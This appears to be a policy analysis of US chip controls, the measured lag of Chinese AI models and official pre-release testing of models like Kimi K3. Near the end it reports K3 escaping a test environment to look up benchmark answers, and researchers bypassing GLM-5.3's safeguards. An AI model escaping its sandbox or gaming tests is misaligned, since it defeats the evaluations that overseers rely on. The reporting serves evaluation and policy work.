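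Washington knew about remote access to chips long before Kimi K3. In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, according to Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Commerce Department had drafted its own rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand, but shelved them. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate a contract for computing time, because it had built its powers around the movement of physical goods (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

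K3 made the issue more urgent. Within days of Michael Kratsios's accusations against Moonshot, which he had not coordinated with the Commerce Department, BIS's enforcement staff began a review. According to Stanciuc, they listed countries with black markets that moved restricted chips into China and, separately, countries where Chinese companies used such chips remotely. The second list went beyond ordinary enforcement work because remote use was not illegal. Officials also said that smugglers were moving H200s, whose sale to China the president had just allowed.

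Smuggling and legal access need different remedies. Customs officers and prosecutors can act against smugglers as soon as they have evidence, but stopping legal access requires changing the rules. The controls therefore failed to stop K3 partly because the law allowed some of the access, whatever BIS eventually proves about Moonshot's conduct.

The new rule that BIS published on 15 November avoids the legal difficulty by requiring licences for chips supplied to data centres that serve Chinese companies above a set limit, rather than regulating the rental contracts. The owner also needs a licence if a data centre passes the limit after the chips have arrived. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 newer B200s. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence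 or "face future export restrictions". BIS is probably threatening their future supply because it has little control over chips it has already allowed to be exported.

The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips going to American-owned companies are exempt if the seller reports the sales. Another exemption covers chips for the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. This exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model.

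K3's role in prompting the rule is debatable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the growth of cloud computing as the reason for the rule and mentions no model. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that the pressure came from outside the Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster mentions worries about diverted chips and an expectation that Congress would scrutinise the administration closely. K3 most likely revived a measure that the House had already backed and the Commerce Department had set aside. Officials learned little about the gap from the model, but they acted on it within four months.

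### What the new limit allows

The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that their owners have linked to work as one. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, a site just below the limit would take about 13 months to repeat K3's pretraining if the lower estimate of its compute is right, and more than two years if the higher one is. No company competing at the frontier would wait that long. On the lower estimate, a company could finish in a month by renting space at 13 such sites, but if it connected them for a single training run, BIS would probably treat them as one data centre.

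Efficiency gains weaken the limit over time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model as good as K3 will need only a tenth as much by July 2027. One site just below the limit could then train it in six to twelve weeks. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, training would take four to nine months. So the limit could keep a rival from training next year's best models on rented chips, but it would only briefly delay the rival in matching this year's.

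The limit on what any one data centre abroad can supply without a licence also covers only rented chips. Nvidia and Huawei together shipped about 1.25 million AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, and the US government has approved sales far above that limit. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic. If most of the nearly 900,000 chips that the House committee counted were H200s, their combined computing power was over 1,000 times the limit. An official who thinks that compute still constrains China would have difficulty defending both the limit and the approved sales.

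### Signs of a slowdown

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese developers were falling behind schedule. People familiar with the matter said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so K4 would be due in January 2027 on the old schedule. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, puts the delayed release at around mid-2027.

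Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to one source quoted by The Business Times, the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These reports are weaker evidence about chip controls than the headlines suggest. The rule was one week old, and existing data centres still had almost three months to obtain licences, so it can hardly have caused Z.ai to miss a November deadline. The source blamed that delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot's doubled interval is a forecast that assumes the loss of all overseas access. The rule does not require that, because BIS will consider licences case by case.

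Limits on distillation were tightening at the same time. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were distillation attempts (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). It tied more than 23 million of them to Moonshot, which had told Chinese media in July that K3's performance came from its own design improvements. Constantin reports that Moonshot has now turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. If Moonshot slows down in 2027, either chip controls or limits on distillation could be responsible. The two may also reinforce each other, because a developer that can no longer copy good training data needs more compute to produce its own.

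GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of the model behind its stopgap, GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters. A developer can easily miss a deadline when training a model that much larger than its last. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 will matter less.

The sources are anonymous, and some probably have an interest in how outsiders explain the delays. A company with a late model would rather blame Washington than its own engineers, and one that wants chips or money from Beijing has a reason to emphasise how badly it needs them. American officials and AI companies can cite the same story as evidence that their measures work. Concern about investors might instead discourage companies from disclosing delays. Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, so reports of a delay could hurt its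 share price.

Named companies have described shortages too. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote far more compute to research. Tencent's statement is the better evidence, because misleading investors carries a legal risk. But neither statement shows how much of the shortage was due to American rules, because chips were scarce everywhere and Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's.

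Changes in contracts and prices are harder to fake than forecasts. According to 陳, Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Nvidia has asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but could have other causes.

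At the October price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 B300s for a year. If a B300 provides about as much compute as a B200, which the rule treats as a little over two H100s, that equals around 5,000 H100s. By the earlier estimate, this is three to six times the compute Moonshot used to pretrain K3. The length and price of the contract are not public, so the real amount of compute could differ a good deal, but the loss is large enough to affect K4. KIberblick also cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to K3's development. If that is right, compute did limit Moonshot, and the old controls failed to stop it getting what it needed.

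To replace the lost capacity, Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe will help only partly, because the limit on serving Chinese companies applies there too. 陳's sources doubt that computing power inside China can make up the shortfall.

A six-month delay roughly matches a simple estimate. If a developer makes up for lost chips by waiting for better methods, six months offsets the loss of about two-fifths of its compute when efficiency triples each year, and about two-thirds when it improves tenfold. A company that relies mainly on foreign data centres could plausibly lose that much. Doubling the time between Moonshot's major models would also raise the average age of its newest one from three months to six, but other Chinese developers could release strong models in the meantime.

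### How much compute new methods need

Controls could also slow a rival by leaving it too few chips to discover better methods. Anthropic and RAND both make this point in reply to the argument that scarcity makes Chinese laboratories more inventive. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that many important discoveries needed surprisingly little compute.

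Peter Barnett, who also wrote *The Closing Window*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those the two models inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. Where a paper lacked details, he asked some of the authors.

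The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, on a single machine with eight chips. One H800 running at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3 could do that much work in about 33 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Their inventors could prove that the result was unchanged without training a model, though they sometimes needed many chips to test the method at scale. Tests of ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model across many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

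Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting it to hardware as fast as eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

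The result is somewhat more credible because it is inconvenient for Barnett, who wants governments to limit compute, and it explains why he also proposes limits on research.

But the method probably understates how much compute a laboratory needs. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out the failures. The first paper on a new method also often tests it on small models, so a company has to check that it still works on large ones before risking an expensive training run. In Denain and Wu's data, work outside the final training run used most of the research compute. Barnett's catalogue also omits closed models and post-training. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations he listed for V3, and he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

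The compute used to develop new methods is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. The speed of the hardware used for them rose about 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which is more than a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. A large Chinese company could still find 1,000 suitable chips in China, so the new licensing rule would mainly affect start-ups that rent most of their compute.

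Tadepalli's formula, described earlier, gives research compute a much larger role. The two results are partly compatible because Barnett studied methods that researchers published over the past decade, while Tadepalli modeled a company that now uses AI to run experiments on a very large scale. Barnett's evidence is more direct for 2022 to 2025, but it becomes a weaker guide as more of the research depends on running AI models.

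Chip controls can still delay a rival whose methods improve as fast as anyone's, but the delay would stay roughly constant if the ratio between the two sides' compute did not change. For the lead to widen, as McGuire predicts, the rival would have to fall further behind in chips or improve its methods more slowly than others do.

### What to look for by mid-2027

McGuire expects a larger American lead by the summer of 2027, about when Moonshot's K4 would be due if the company does lose its overseas compute. K4's release date alone will not be enough to judge the rule, because if the model appears in January or February, Moonshot will have done most of the training before the deadline for existing data centres.

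If K4 appears in June, the delay could be caused by the chip rule, the distillation safeguards or Moonshot's own problems. Comparing Moonshot with Chinese developers that have more chips at home, such as Z.ai, which has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips, would help separate these causes. The distillation safeguards should slow both kinds of developer, while the rule on overseas data centres should mainly slow companies that rent capacity there.

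| Moonshot and others that rent abroad | Developers with chips at home | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late | On schedule | The limits on overseas chips are working |
| Late | Late | Distillation safeguards, or a problem common to all Chinese developers |
| On schedule | On schedule | Neither measure slows them much, or companies are evading both |
| On schedule | Late | Problems at particular companies |

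The comparison is rough. Z.ai's source expects the new rule to affect GLM-5.5 as well, so Z.ai does not clearly represent companies with chips at home. Only a handful of Chinese companies train models this large, and each may release one by June. A model should also count as "on schedule" only if it improves on its predecessor by about as much as earlier releases did, because a company under pressure can put a new name on a minor update.

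BIS could make the results much easier to interpret by publishing how much computing power it licenses. If it approves most applications and K4 arrives on time, that will show that the administration chose not to restrict Moonshot. If it refuses most of them and K4 still arrives by March with a large improvement, supporters of controls will have to explain where the compute came from. If Moonshot used smuggled chips, that would suggest enforcement failed. If it trained K4 on Chinese chips, or with far less compute than it used for K3, that would be strong evidence that limits on overseas access no longer slow an efficient rival much.

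## How far Chinese models trail American ones

McGuire predicts that the American lead will be wider by the summer of 2027, but checking this requires an agreed way to measure the lead. In the spring of 2026 the American government judged DeepSeek's newest model to be eight months behind the best American ones, while based on DeepSeek's own test results, it was only two months behind. That six-month difference is as long as the delay Moonshot expects if it loses its overseas chips.

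### Turning test scores into months

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, about a week after DeepSeek released the model. It used item response theory, a method from school testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

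CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulty of tasks from 16 benchmarks by finding the values that best fitted the models' results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. Because the method accounts for difficulty, it can compare models that attempted different tasks.

The odds that a model solves a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale similar to chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400)).

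The practical effect of this gap depends on the task. GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time on tasks where V4 succeeds 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on tasks where V4 succeeds 90% of the time. Two models of very different ability can therefore look almost equal on an easy benchmark.

To convert points into months, CAISI plotted the best public models from each country by release date and fitted a trend line to each group. The lag is how long ago the American line was at the level the Chinese line has reached now, which came to about eight months. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

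CAISI gives V4's score a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points equals only about two weeks of progress. Random error in V4's score cannot explain a six-month disagreement with DeepSeek.

### Why CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed

According to DeepSeek's results, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. But CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 999, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times V4's. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one public science test, so the way it ran the model probably doesn't explain the difference. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

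| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
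| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but did much worse on the last three tests, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so no developer can have trained on it.

*How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and also found a smaller gap on public tests (4 to 6 months) than on private ones (8 to 10 months). The most likely reason is that developers optimise their models for the tests they can see. Followers have more to gain from this than leaders, because they rely on high public scores to get noticed.

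Outsiders cannot check private tests, so a Chinese developer has little reason to trust an American agency that uses them to mark its model. CAISI says in its defence that it committed to its set of tests before it saw any results. That rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well, but the original selection could still have favoured American strengths.

CAISI also gave its five subject areas equal weight, so hacking and abstract reasoning, with one test each, together made up two-fifths of V4's result, while three mathematics tests shared one-fifth. A security agency can reasonably give hacking that much weight, but a company choosing a model for its accountants would not.

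CAISI's cost comparison is easier to fault. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. V4's price looks less remarkable next to that of a small, cheap model than it would next to GPT-5.5's, although GPT-5.4 mini's score of 749 suggests that the two models were fairly matched on ability.

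CAISI's prices also went out of date quickly. It used DeepSeek's list price of $3.48 per million output tokens, which had fallen to $0.87 by mid-July, according to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). None of this affects the eight-month figure.

Public leaderboards showed a much smaller gap. DeepSeek's V4 scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb converts these scores into a lag in months by finding the earliest closed model with the same score. By this method V4 was 2.2 months behind, very close to DeepSeek's own figure, while V3 had been 9.8 months behind in December 2024.

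*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and calls it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. The index is probably the better guide for an official who wants to know whether businesses will switch to a Chinese model. CAISI's figure is the better guide to what V4 can do on hard, unfamiliar problems.

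### Forecasts that failed

Forecasts of the gap have a poor record. Tech Buzz China reports that in early 2023, participants at a closed-door session for Chinese technology investors broadly agreed that China's models were about two years behind. In 2024, before releasing its first reasoning model, o1-preview, OpenAI told American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's work with the military and intelligence agencies, described the company's shock when DeepSeek caught up first. DeepSeek's R1 appeared a little over four months after o1-preview. OpenAI had the timing right but had expected an American company to catch up first.

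In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long" (Morales, 2026, *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*). Gordon reports that many observers, including Amodei, did not expect a Chinese model to come close to the best American ones for another six months. Kimi K3 appeared four weeks after Tang's reply.

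Some commentators then overstated how far China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based its claim mainly on results from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In the broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. These are real strengths, but Arena measures which answer people prefer, and few people give it problems hard enough to separate the best models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned on the day of the release that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability.

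On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 scored 57, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated that this put K3 about one and a half months behind. scaling01 then repeated the calculation with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, as CAISI's method does, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With preliminary scores, that index put K3 about five months behind and the two countries' trend lines about six months apart. One reason was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

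The long-term forecast also depends on the choice of index. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch AI's.

Other analysts relied more on judgement. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap to three to five months, from an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, with a best guess of six. He also quotes Greenblatt's estimate of about eight months, which rests on how well K3 does mathematics without step-by-step reasoning. This tests pretraining, where Mowshowitz also thinks K3 is furthest behind. McGuire puts China six to eight months behind overall, and the joint British and American test of K3's hacking ability gave a similar figure.

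| Model | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine tests in five areas | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis's index | 2.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis's index | 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Interconnects, judgement | 3 to 5 months |
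| Kimi K3 | Mowshowitz, judgement | 4 months or more, probably 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Greenblatt, quality of pretraining | 8 months |

Mowshowitz also points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. An analyst who extended that line would have expected a model about as good as K3 to appear in July. Most people who were surprised had been judging the gap by the last Chinese release they noticed.

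### The gap in December 2026

The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), measures the time from the first day a public closed model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. According to the company's *开放权重模型比较*, this index is an item response theory estimate, unlike its better-known Intelligence Index.

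| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 by 3 December, although the model had not changed. A lag grows by a day for every day without a new release and drops when one arrives, so estimates made in the week of a Chinese release are the lowest that anyone will publish for months. The lag also depends on which date is counted as the release. Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before it released the weights, so using the announcement date would cut K3's lag from 95 days to 84.

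Raschka's scores can also be used to check the summer's forecasts. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, so by this measure Tang was right, and China had a Fable-class open model by early November, almost two months before the quarter Musk had named. scaling01 had forecast that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December, with a 90% interval that began on 7 November. The article rates Mythos Preview and Fable 5 as almost equal, so K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview a few days before that interval began. But the forecast used Epoch AI's index, so the comparison is approximate.

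The latest forecasts instead suggest that the gap will widen. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to as much as nine months because of chip controls and stricter measures against distillation. Given this record, officials should treat nine months as another guess to check against the next model releases.

### What a lag in months tells a planner

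All these figures compare public models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public could not use Fable 5 until June. SemiAnalysis estimates that Fable was released about 114 days after Mythos finished training, and notes that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. If American companies usually wait 114 days and Moonshot releases almost immediately, K3's lag would be about seven months rather than 95 days. That estimate is probably too high, since Mythos was an unusually guarded model.

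Planners need to know the gap between publicly released models to judge what criminals can download and whether banks can buy something better to defend themselves. To compare what the two governments could do in a crisis, they need the gap between unreleased models, which nobody outside the companies can calculate.

The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average. But on hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at it, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

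Chinese models may trail by less in biology. Mowshowitz reports that K3 beat GPT-5.5, the leading American model at the end of April, on a test of judgement in computational biology. Fable refused most of the questions, and nobody had tested Mythos. The test does not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but the result is a reason not to assume that China is equally far behind in everything.

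Many estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about three months behind K3.1 Pro. Interconnects ranked K3 third in the world in July, above the best models from SpaceX, Meta and Google. The American lead therefore comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a serious setback at either company would shrink it regardless of what China did.

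A lag measures the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, but planners usually want to know when China will match today's best American model. For K3, scaling01 put the lag at about five months. China would match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its launch on Moonshot's own trend, or eleven months after on the trend for China as a whole. The two measures would be equal only if both countries improved at the same steady pace.

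Each month of lag also represents more progress than it used to. Mozilla fitted METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Assuming that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress became twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. As in the earlier example of the leader and the follower, if the lag fell from eight months to four while the pace doubled, the follower would be no stronger relative to the leader.

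UK AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in 2026, before K3. Mowshowitz thinks the two ranges represent roughly the same amount of progress, because more progress now happens each month.

The lag in months also depends on which American company's pace is used to measure it. Epoch AI's average gap is 8 points on its index. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 points a year and OpenAI about 14, so 8 points is a little under four months of progress for Anthropic and nearly seven for OpenAI.

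The gap in ability is the better measure for competition between states, and it may not have narrowed much. The lag in months matters more to defenders, because a hospital does not replace its computers any faster when AI improves more quickly. A shorter lag therefore hurts them even if the gap in ability stays the same. Lambert argues that three, six and nine months are all very little time to prepare, so the dispute between CAISI and DeepSeek matters less for slow defences than for fast ones. A bank that needs two months to test and install software patches could manage with the eight-month lag that CAISI estimates but would have no time to spare with DeepSeek's two.

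## When governments should test a rival's new model

If a bank needs two months to install patches, how early it knows to start depends on when somebody tests the new model. Official testers have published results on Chinese models between one week and eight months after release.

| Model | Announced | Weights public | Official results | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
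| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | Late April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About a week |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Late August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 8 December 2026 | 46 days |

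The 22 days for GLM-5.2 is a minimum. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) gives 8 July as the completion date but includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so readers got this version at least nine days after the assessment was completed. Moonshot had already announced K3 by then.

The long wait for an evaluation of R1 had a political cause. The Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, and a month later President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the September report as a response to that instruction. By September, DeepSeek had released two newer models, and downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12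 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. That finding came too late for companies that had adopted DeepSeek in the spring.

The delay in testing Kimi K2 Thinking mattered less because, according to CAISI, users had downloaded it only a tenth as often in its first month as they had R1 at the same age.

### Why open weights set a deadline

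Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a test can influence the release only if the results are ready before the developer publishes the weights. Kimi K3 is the only model in the table that officials assessed in time.

Even then, they could only have warned defenders or asked Moonshot to wait. The 2026 American proposals for government approval before release would not have changed that. An American law could penalise American companies that host an unapproved model, but it could not compel a company in Beijing to submit one for testing. CAISI cannot compel American developers either. It works with developers through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the body's new name.

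The Chinese developer Z.ai has since delayed a release voluntarily. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously justified a delay publicly on safety grounds. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out, so the pause ended without any official result.

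The pause does not seem to have produced strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

Moonshot left 11 days between announcing K3 and releasing its weights, and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. CAISI took 22 days to complete its full assessment of GLM-5.2. A one-week test would have fitted into all three gaps so far between announcement and release, but a thorough one would not have fitted into any of them.

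Testing a model before its weights are released limits the range of tests as well as the time for them. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro broadly within about a week because the weights were already public and it could run the model on its own rented chips. With K3, the testers had about the same amount of time but no weights, and UK AISI and CAISI attributed their "selective set" of tests to the way the model was hosted. Testing through someone else's servers can also expose private test questions to the developer. A thorough test is much easier once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to influence the release.

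### The one-week test of Kimi K3

The two agencies used one benchmark and one simulated network. The benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches across all the flaws. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine.

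The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
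| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs out of 10 | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was clearly behind on every measure, and the gap in full exploits is too large to be chance. K3 achieved none in 41 attempts, so its true success rate is probably below 7%.

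The single complete run is harder to interpret, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries seven times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $46 for GLM-5.2. K3 cost about 3.4 times as much on the standard tests that Taboga compared, so seven attempts would cost roughly $1,000. But a real network would have defenders, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the simulation had none and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. The agencies concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access.

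The comparison with American models is also narrower than the headlines implied, because the agencies switched off those models' system-level safeguards to find out the most they could do. A criminal using the public versions would face the safeguards, whereas K3 did not refuse to help with attacks. The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is therefore the relevant one for a defence ministry, but it overstates how much more dangerous the American models are in the hands of the ordinary criminals a police force worries about.

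### What a week left out

K3's overall hacking score had a wider margin of error than every other model's because it came from ExploitBench alone, while the others drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. ExploitBench scores can also vary between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the K3 comparison, presumably because the set-up differed. That three-point difference is small compared with K3's distance from the leaders, but it is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

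The joint test covered only hacking, so the July report gave officials no information about whether K3 could help somebody make a pathogen. In its longer assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI also tested software engineering, science, mathematics and resistance to hijacking, and found that the model answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did.

The agencies also did not try to make K3 as dangerous as a determined user could. They did not have its weights, so they could not retrain it. UK AISI thought its earlier results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably slightly understated what those models could do, because it had not tuned its methods to them.

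Some of what was missed that week came out later. The security firm Irregular ran K3 on its own servers, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model of any kind had done so. K3 still completed nothing on Irregular's hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software. In August, K3 also escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Such behaviour takes time to find and casts some doubt on any score from a test with internet access.

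### How quickly the result aged

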